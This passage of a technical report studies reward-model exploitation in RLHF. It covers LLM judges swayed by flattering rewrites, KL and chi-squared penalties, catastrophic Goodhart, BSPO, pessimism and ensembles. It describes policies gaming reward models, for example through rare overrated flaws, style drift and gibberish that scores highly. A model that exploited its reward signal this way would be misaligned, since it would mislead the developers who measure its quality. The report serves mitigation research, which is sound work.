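Three experiments tested the effect on policies. In the first, raters compared two policies that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each policy as a whole. Across 401 such cases, training on amounts favoured the preferred policy 90% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 83% of the time. In the second, a gold reward model supplied exact reward gaps. Fitting those gaps produced a 50% higher average gold reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

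The third experiment used the human amounts to train a chatbot, and the gains were smaller. Training with the amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO, which doesn't use them. When the researchers weighted each case by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better when the responses differed only in style (66.7% against 55.6%), as expected if the amounts shift training towards correcting more important mistakes.

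These results support asking about strength, but they don't show that it makes a reward model harder to exploit, because none of the experiments looked for the point at which further training lowers true quality. Squared error gives large amounts a lot of influence, so a rater who badly overestimates one improvement can distort the model more than someone who picks the worse option in an ordinary comparison.

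### When the rater is an AI

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which can score one response at a time or compare two. The evidence on which method works better is mixed, partly because AI judges detect small differences more readily when given both responses together.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that this sensitivity can be useful. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so it gave both responses the same score in 60% of the 7,000 pairs in one test. Choosing the higher-scoring response, with ties broken at random, captured only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. Having GPT-5 compare the responses directly captured 61%. When the scores tied but the reference labels did not, its direct choices were right 78.5% of the time.

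Comparisons lost their advantage in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a limit on computing. They did worse than scores under that limit, both for GPT-5 in a small pilot and for a smaller judge. Comparing every pair takes six judgements for four responses and 120 for sixteen, whereas scoring takes one per response. Landesberg tested a single round of selection from fixed responses and did not train a policy.

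The same sensitivity can lead judges to choose confidently between responses that differ only trivially. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the consistency of two AI judges on fixed responses. The judges gave pairs of responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners when asked to compare, and often changed their choice when asked again.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, come closer to testing exploitation. They rewrote the response that a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when comparing the two directly, but only 9% of the time when scoring them separately.

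A judge that gives everything the same score would never switch either, so the lower figure could mean that scoring is insensitive. The researchers therefore tested responses that broke formatting instructions, which a program can check. When they made the faulty responses more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two of its three instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as before, so on this task at least, scoring was sensitive to the mistakes but not to the tone.

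Landesberg's responses came from models that were not optimized for that judge, whereas a policy in training picks up any change in tone that raises its reward. Tripathi and colleagues' result is therefore a warning for long training runs, while Landesberg's is more relevant to choosing between a few finished answers. But Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting was a single deliberate edit, and neither study trained policies against both kinds of judge to see which would fail first.

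### Spending a small budget

Suppose a developer has 200 hours of human rating time for a writing assistant. Reading and comparing two responses takes 2.5 minutes, adding the strength of the preference brings this to 2.7, and scoring one response takes 1.25. One reasonable plan looks like this:

| Purpose | Hours | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on pairs that experts have already judged | 10 | 120 comparisons and 240 scores |
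| Comparisons with strength | 120 | About 2,670 |
| Scores for single responses | 25 | 1,200 |
| Reserve for the trained policy's own responses | 45 | 1,000 comparisons with strength |

The pilot uses the rule of Shah and colleagues. If comparisons and scores put the same share of pairs in the wrong order, scores are better, because two scores take as long as one comparison and also show the size of the gap. If scores get 31% of pairs wrong, as with the piano notes, comparisons need an error rate of about 25% or less to measure the gap better, assuming normally distributed noise and gaps of similar size. With 120 pairs, a difference must be at least about 11 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. If the pilot is inconclusive, the human evidence favours comparisons.

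Asking people how strong their preference is means collecting about 210 fewer comparisons out of a possible 2,880, which seems a good trade if some mistakes matter much more than others. If all mistakes are about equally serious, the extra comparisons may be more useful.

The developer also has to decide how many people should judge each pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* improved accuracy by up to 1.4 points by filtering out disagreements, but this required several labels per pair, and the paper didn't test whether spreading the same number of labels over more pairs would have worked better. With so few labels, I would not collect three for every pair.

 

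Using only one rater for most pairs lets the same number of judgements cover more kinds of behaviour. A second rater for one pair in ten is enough to estimate how often raters disagree.

The 1,200 scores show which prompts have only bad answers, which the comparisons can't. Each rater should score the same 20 responses early on, so that the developer can measure how strict each one is. If a rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 20 responses measures that rater's strictness to within about 0.22 points. Comparing answers to different prompts is another way to put them on the same scale. Sun and colleagues found that it also improved reward models on two further datasets, as judged by a gold reward model. If the assistant will only ever choose among answers to one prompt, the developer can skip the scores and buy about 555 more comparisons.

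A reward model should train on scores and comparisons together to keep the information from both. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained first on scores from 0 to 4 and then on comparisons. The second stage made it more accurate, but its final outputs ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so they no longer corresponded to the original scale.

The reserve is for behaviour that doesn't exist yet, the kind on which the frozen reward models failed in the Atari experiments.

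An AI judge can help decide which pairs people should see. If it gives two responses the same score but prefers one in a direct comparison, regardless of their order, that preference may reflect a real difference or only a more confident tone. Finding out which is worth 2.7 minutes of a human rater's time.

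## Does staying close to the original policy prevent exploitation?

People will never rate most of the responses a policy could produce. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy. Developers hope that the reward model can accurately score the responses of a policy that stays close. How well this works depends on where the reward model's errors are and how large they get.

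### The policy that the penalty produces

Take one prompt, and write $\pi_0$ for the reference policy and $r$ for the proxy reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Now define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the first formula gives $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

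We can apply this to the earlier reward model, which scores one response in a thousand at 8 when it is worth −2.

| β | Flawed share of output | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward if all scores were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 64% | 3.98 | 5.51 | −0.93 | 1.00 |

With β = 4, the policy is safe but barely better than the reference policy. With β = 1, a perfect reward model would give four times the improvement, but this one makes the policy much worse than before training. The best β is about 1.9, and it yields only 0.39. The change is abrupt because halving β squares the multiplier $e^{8/\beta}$, which rises from 55 at β = 2 to 2,981 at β = 1.

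A β that is safe for one flaw can be unsafe for another. If the reward model scored the flawed responses 16 instead of 8, β = 2 would raise their share to 72%. The developer doesn't know the size of the worst flaw, and the proxy reward rises with each row down the table.

The simplified step-by-step training reached these same three policies after one, two and four updates. In this example, weakening the penalty therefore has the same effect as training for longer, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping.

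### Very large errors at almost no cost

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$. Incomes and stock-market returns are examples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as we like.

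In the proof, the policy shifts a small amount of probability to very high scores, raising the chance of scoring above a high value $t$ to $c/t$. The average score rises by at least about $c$, since the policy now scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$. If the original chance was $p$, the KL divergence is at most roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/p)$. For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail with a light one, using $c = 10$.

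| Score threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL cost if the old chance was $1/t^3$ | KL cost if the old chance was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

Users could hardly tell such a policy from the reference policy, because at least 99% of its responses come from the reference policy's usual output. Its huge average proxy reward comes from the rest. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change the average true reward only slightly, however high the proxy reward. They call this combination of high proxy reward and almost no gain in true reward catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't require the errors to be independent of true reward.

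Changing β doesn't help here. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy, and training can always increase the proxy reward by more than it increases the penalty. But the theorem doesn't establish which high-scoring policy a training run would find. It might find one that has moved far from the original policy and really has improved. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target. The policy can then keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up real quality to stay within the target.

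Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit if the errors and true rewards are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit. The earlier example of a reward model with normal noise shows why. The multiplier $e^{(\text{true reward} + \text{noise})/\beta}$ splits into two factors. The noise factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so the policy earns a true reward of 1/β, exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The noise only makes the policy drift further from the original, to 1 nat instead of 0.5 when β = 1.

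Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. No error in the rare-flaw example exceeds 10, so the errors are light-tailed, but β = 1 still gives a true reward of −0.93 because the overrated responses are bad. Kwa and colleagues offer the same explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, and acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

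### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed, but its scores for the chat model's text, which is closer to what a real policy would write, looked light-tailed.

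Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more from the same divergence by choosing good ordinary responses.

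This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only two models from around 2023 and one search method. The later search for gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers found much higher scores in a newer reward model. Those scores alone don't show a heavy tail, which also depends on how likely the reference policy was to write the gibberish. A real reward model also has a highest possible score, because it can accept only finitely many inputs. The practical question is therefore whether its scores are distributed like a heavy tail over the range that training reaches.

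Developers can remove the tail by capping the scores, just as they can clip predictions that fall outside a grading scale. In the rare-flaw example, capping every score at 3 would cut the flawed share at β = 1 from 64% to 1.2% and raise true reward from −0.93 to 0.95. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do harm when large differences in reward are real. A stock-trading policy with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a bad one.

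### Distance from the wrong place

If a policy always gives the same response, its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is the probability of that response under the reference policy. For the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, the divergence would be about 1,340 nats, so a KL penalty is a good defence against nonsense that the reference policy would almost never produce. But the robot in the earlier drawer experiment already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, and doing so every time would give a divergence of less than 2 nats. The penalty offers little protection against a mistake that the reference policy makes regularly.

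It also measures distance from the reference policy, whereas the reward model's accuracy depends on the rated data. These can be quite different if the developer uses a public dataset whose responses came from other models. Suppose a policy can answer in three styles:

| Style | Share of reference policy's output | Share of rated data | KL cost of always using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | 60% | 50% | 0.5 nats |
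| Bulleted lists | 39.9% | 0% | 0.9 nats |
| Worked examples | 0.1% | 50% | 6.9 nats |

The reward model was trained on many worked examples and no lists, so its scores for lists are guesses. Yet the penalty strongly discourages worked examples and hardly affects lists. No value of β corrects this, because a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from writing lists would also stop it from writing worked examples.

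In games and robotics, a small change in a policy's actions can also greatly change the situations it encounters. Suppose a delivery robot's route takes 100 steps, and the reference policy turns left at the first junction 99% of the time. A new policy always turns right, then follows the reference policy exactly. The two policies differ at only one step, so their KL divergence averages just 0.046 nats per step, but the new policy spends nearly all of the route on streets the reference policy seldom visited.

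Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They estimate these changes by training a second network to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the original's. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, this gave higher true reward than penalising changes in the actions alone. The choice between the two penalties matters less for a language model that writes one response at a time, because the penalties for individual tokens add up to the KL divergence between whole responses.

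### Penalties based on chi-squared divergence

If a response becomes $w$ times as likely under the new policy, its errors also count $w$ times as much. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits the new policy's average error:

$$\text{average error under new policy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{average of } w^2} \times \sqrt{\text{average squared error}}$$

Both averages on the right are over the reference policy's responses. The average of $w^2$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $(w-1)^2$. Chi-squared divergence therefore measures how much a reward model's test error could grow when the policy changes, if the reference policy generated the test responses.

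In the rare-flaw example with a KL penalty and β = 1, the drift is only 4 nats, but the average of $w^2$ is about 415. The test error has a root mean square of 0.316, so the inequality limits the average error to at most 6.44, which matches the actual error to two decimal places.

Chi-squared divergence also heavily penalizes the trick used in the proof about heavy tails. The two policies in that table have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million.

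If we subtract β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y) - t}{\beta}\right)$$

where $t$ is whatever threshold makes the new probabilities add up to one. The multiplier now grows in a straight line with the score. If scores span a range of 10 and β is 1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, whereas under a KL penalty the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

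In the rare-flaw example, the best chi-squared penalty has β near 0.07 and gives a true reward of 1.6, four times what the best KL penalty achieves. β doesn't need to be exact, since any value from 0.03 to 0.2 gives more than 1.4. Best-of-80 does better still, with a true reward of 2.09 and a drift of at most 3.4 nats, because it can't make any response more than 80 times as likely. The number of nats is therefore a poor guide to safety, since two policies can drift about equally far while one improves and the other gets much worse.

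Laidlaw and colleagues connect the penalty to the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}$$

If the correlation ρ is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and proxy reward rises by 0.9, then true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. A developer can't calculate ρ without measuring true reward, but could estimate it from a sample of new human ratings.

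### A one-line change to DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* applies this idea to DPO. DPO treats $\beta \ln w$ as a response's reward. The paper's method, χPO, uses $\beta(w + \ln w)$ instead, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Raising a response's implicit reward by $5\beta$ from its starting value requires making the response 148 times as likely under DPO, but only 4.5 times as likely under χPO.

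An example from the paper shows the effect when data are scarce. Suppose a safe response worth 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses make up 0.5% each, one worth 1 and the other 0, and everything else is worth 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the reward model could then easily mix them up. If it does, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 produces a policy that gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20. A chi-squared penalty with the same β limits that response to 3.5% and raises the average to 0.48. With the best β for each penalty, the averages are 0.42 for KL and 0.49 for chi-squared.

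The paper proves that χPO's shortfall against any other policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is the average of $w^2$ for that other policy. $C$ is 2 for a policy that always gives the safe response and 200 for one that always gives the excellent rare response, so matching the second policy takes far more data. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, even if a well-covered policy would be good enough.

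The theorem isn't precise enough to calculate how many comparisons a real project needs, because its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β also depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Finally, the theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the rated responses. If other models wrote them, chi-squared divergence from the reference policy also fails to measure how far the trained policy is from the rated responses.

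The researchers tested χPO by training a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

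χPO did much better when the penalty was weak or training was long. But at the best setting for each method, the difference was well within the margin of error, and χPO also got worse after four passes with β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at the same β also favours χPO somewhat, because the same β restrains the policy more. The table is good evidence that χPO is harder to ruin with a poor choice of settings. It is much weaker evidence that χPO produces a better policy than carefully tuned DPO.

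In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a wider family of penalties called Rényi divergences. The one of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. They prove that limiting these divergences also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which creates heavy tails without changing the order of responses. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

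The heavy tails in that experiment were artificial. The researchers also used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty overall.

### Keeping to tokens found in the rated data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which tries to keep the policy within the region that the rated data cover, rather than choosing a better distance from the reference policy. BSPO uses the same test of familiarity as before, in which a token counts as supported if the reward model gives it a nonzero probability.

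BSPO changes the value function, which here estimates future reward after each token. The usual Bellman operator, a rule for updating these estimates, sets a token's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the policy's next token. BSPO applies this rule only to supported tokens:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported in } s \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

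Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $s'$ is the text with that token added, and $Q_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the value the policy could actually achieve.

Suppose that after a certain word, the policy chooses a supported token worth 5 in 90% of cases and an unsupported token in the other 10%. Ordinary training with the reward model would value the unsupported token at 12, and so the word at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12 = 5.7, ignoring discounting. BSPO replaces the 12 with, say, −15, which lowers the word's value to 3. Training then makes the unsupported token rarer, and as it disappears, the word's value rises to 5, which is the correct value for a policy that uses only supported tokens.

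The temporary fall to 3 is the only way BSPO lowers the value of supported text. The researchers prove that, with exact value estimates and policy updates, the policy keeps improving until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only supported tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out reward model errors on supported responses, and the proxy agreed with the gold model on only about three quarters of those.

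The assumption about zero probabilities is also a problem in practice, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The researchers therefore treat a token as unsupported if its probability is below 1 in 10,000. Thresholds down to 1 in a million worked about as well, while 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million led to slower improvement.

A response can be strange even if each of its tokens passes this test. If a response had 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, every token would count as supported, but the whole sequence would have a probability of $10^{-300}$. Repeated apologies or a fluent false claim might pass easily. The test could also reject a correct surname because it is rare.

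In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising with BSPO and finished higher than with any of the five alternatives. KL penalties of various strengths either kept the policy close to its starting point or let the gold reward fall, and the fall began at KL divergences where the gold reward was still rising with BSPO. This supports the idea that the rated data matter more than distance from the original policy alone. BSPO also kept its lead when the researchers added 15% label noise to the proxy's training data.

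A further test used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset without relabelling by a gold model. The BSPO policy beat the starting policy 57.5% of the time after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158, while the win rate of ordinary PPO without a KL penalty fell from 50.8% to 46.8%. The paper calls this human evaluation, but GPT-4o did the judging. Earlier sections of this report described the decline of ordinary PPO in these runs as a human judgement, but that judgement also came from GPT-4o.

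### When can developers drop the penalty?

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the reward has fewer errors to exploit, so a KL penalty is less useful. The penalty may also keep the policy from learning correct solutions that the reference policy rarely produced. Dropping it can make sense if the checking program is hard to exploit.

Success without a penalty on such tasks is weak evidence about learned rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty on two kinds of learned reward. The penalty produced a much better policy with an ordinary reward model, but a worse one with a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. A developer who adds a learned reward for style to a mathematics run should therefore test the penalty again, even if the run had worked well without one.

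## Can a reward model tell where it is guessing?

A penalty on drift discourages unusual responses regardless of how well the reward model can score them. The alternative, called pessimism, is to estimate how reliable each score is and lower the scores that rest on little evidence.

### Scoring at the low end

The simplest pessimistic rule replaces each estimated reward with a lower confidence bound:

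$$\text{pessimistic score} = \hat r(y) - c\,u(y)$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the estimated reward of response $y$, $u(y)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $c$ sets how cautious to be. Suppose people have graded a chatbot's answers written in three styles, and individual grades have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Style | Number of grades | Average | Standard error | Average minus two standard errors |
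|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | 100 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Bulleted lists | 16 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Dialogues | 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A policy that maximises the average grade always writes dialogues, because one person liked one of them. If it maximises the lower bound instead, it writes plain paragraphs.

Pessimism comes with a guarantee that takes only a line to prove. Write $r$ for the true reward and $w = c\,u$ for the margin, and suppose every true reward lies within its margin of the estimate. If $p$ is the option with the highest lower bound and $b$ is the truly best option, then

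$$r(p) \;\ge\; \hat r(p) - w(p) \;\ge\; \hat r(b) - w(b) \;\ge\; r(b) - 2w(b)$$

Under pessimism, the policy therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option. If plain paragraphs are best, that is 0.8 points. Choosing the option with the highest average has a weaker guarantee: the best option's margin plus the chosen option's margin, which here is 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 points. Badly covered options don't weaken the pessimistic guarantee as long as the best option is well covered. But if dialogues are best, the policy could lose up to 8 points on a ten-point scale, so the guarantee rules out very little.

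### When maximum likelihood fails

Zhu and colleagues extend this rule to comparisons, for reward models that add up weighted features. The usual training method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. The pessimistic version considers all weights close enough to these on the rated pairs, and gives a policy the lowest value that any of them implies:

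$$\text{fitted value} - f\sqrt{x^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}x}$$

The vector $x$ is the average features of the policy's responses, measured from some reference point. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the directions in which the two responses in a rated pair tended to differ. The constant $\lambda$ is small, and $f$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

We can test this rule on the toy reward model from the first section, where the better response in every pair was one unit longer and one unit more accurate. With λ = 0.01, the square root is about 1 for a response that differs from the reference point in the same way, and about 42 for one that is five units longer and one unit less accurate. The rule therefore detects that the data provide almost no information about long, wrong answers.

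Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with four options in which the maximum-likelihood policy loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, with high probability. More data may not help maximum likelihood if one option is still rarely compared. Suppose people compare A with B 999 times and A with C once, and A is truly best, one point ahead of C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the one rater who compares A with C has a 27% chance of preferring C, in which case maximum likelihood ranks C first. Another million comparisons of A with B would not correct that ranking. A pessimistic policy with a wide enough margin would not choose C because of a single comparison.

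The guarantee's coverage condition is that the rated pairs differ in the directions that separate the best policy's responses from the reference point, so that the square root stays small for that policy. The pairs don't have to cover the many bad responses a policy could give. If they don't cover the best policy, the theorem still limits the loss relative to any policy they do cover.

The theorem is less useful for calculating how many ratings to buy. Its bound includes the factor $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and this factor grows from about 5 at $R = 1$ to about 150 at $R = 5$. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the rule directly to a neural network, so most practical work has tried to find a substitute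 for the square root.

### Asking several reward models

The most common substitute is an ensemble. A developer trains several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, scores each response with all of them, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst case), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies all three methods to invented scores from five reward models.

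| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, two models overrate it | 6, 5, 1, 1, 0 | 2.6 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Bad, all five overrate it | 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one because two large overestimates are enough to raise its average. The other two rules rank the good response higher.

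Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained ensembles of five proxies, most of them with 44 million parameters, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

In best-of-12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score. These comparisons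 use the score at the end of optimisation, when the gold score for single models was often past its peak, so a developer who already stops at the right time should expect a smaller gain.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

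The average in the formula is over the ensemble's scores $r_i$. The derivation lets an imaginary adversary shift weight towards the lowest scores, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. A very large β penalizes shifting so heavily that the formula gives the mean, while a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

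For the second response in the table, with β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.05, but the variance rule gives −0.32. That is lower than any of the five models' scores, so nothing in the ensemble justifies it. The variance estimate is also poor with so few models. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% for five models, and by the formula for this error, reducing it to 20% would take 51. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

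### Errors that every member shares

All three rules rank the third response in the table first. The five models are wrong by about the same amount, so there is little disagreement to penalise.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that this happens with real preference data. They built some ensembles from models that shared pretraining and differed only in reward training, and others from models with separate pretraining runs. Comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by any constant. If one model scores two answers 12 and 11 and another scores them 1 and 3, the lowest score for each answer comes from the second model only because of this constant. To put the models on a common level, the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

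In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a single reward model picked summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining also made declines rarer in reinforcement learning, but it requires pretraining five language models.

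Even those ensembles did not prevent exploitation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against one, about half of its answers ended up as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the rated data, so the raters had shown no preference for them. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual models in the ensembles also rewarded these changes.

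Disagreement between reward models misses the errors they share. Suppose five models all overrate a response by 3 points, and each also has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the individual error to about 0.2 but leaves the shared error at 3. Subtracting two standard deviations of the disagreement lowers the score by 1 point, so the response is still overrated by about 2. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the one that the average of all possible training runs would produce. If that average is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to the biased result.

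The toy reward model shows how ensemble members can come to share an error. If the developer trains every member with a penalty on large weights, they all end up with weights of 1 and 1, and all give the long, wrong answer 4 extra points. Zhu and colleagues' rule covers every combination of weights that fits the data, whereas an ensemble contains only the ones that training happens to find.

One remedy is to pull each member towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes an ensemble trained this way. In the toy case, a member that starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 ends with 1.5 and 0.5, and one that starts with the opposite signs ends with 0.5 and 1.5. Both fit the rated pairs exactly as before, but the first scores the long, wrong answer 7 and the second scores it 1. The size of this gap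 depends on how widely the engineer spread the starting weights, so it still needs checking against real errors.

The two sets of experiments also differ on whether cautious rules beat the mean. Coste and colleagues found that they did when labels were noisy, while Eisenstein and colleagues found the mean at or near the top in most cases and the worst case generally inferior. I suspect the results differ because the reward models made different kinds of errors. Randomly flipped labels and very small reward models produce a lot of error specific to individual models, which disagreement between them can detect. With real preferences and larger models, more of the error is probably shared.

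### Cheaper estimates

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Many projects therefore train several small heads on one frozen language model. This saves compute, but all the ensemble members then share the same pretraining. Weight averaging instead merges several trained reward models into one by averaging their parameters. Hahami and colleagues describe this as giving up information about disagreement in exchange for robustness.

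Another approach uses a single head and computes the uncertainty from the last layer's embedding, the list of numbers that the network passes to the head. The calculation has the same form as the square root in Zhu and colleagues' rule, with the embedding as the features. For a model with 4,096 features, the matrix it needs has about 17 million numbers, while another full reward model would have billions of parameters. This approach can also flag an unfamiliar response that every head would overrate, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between heads.

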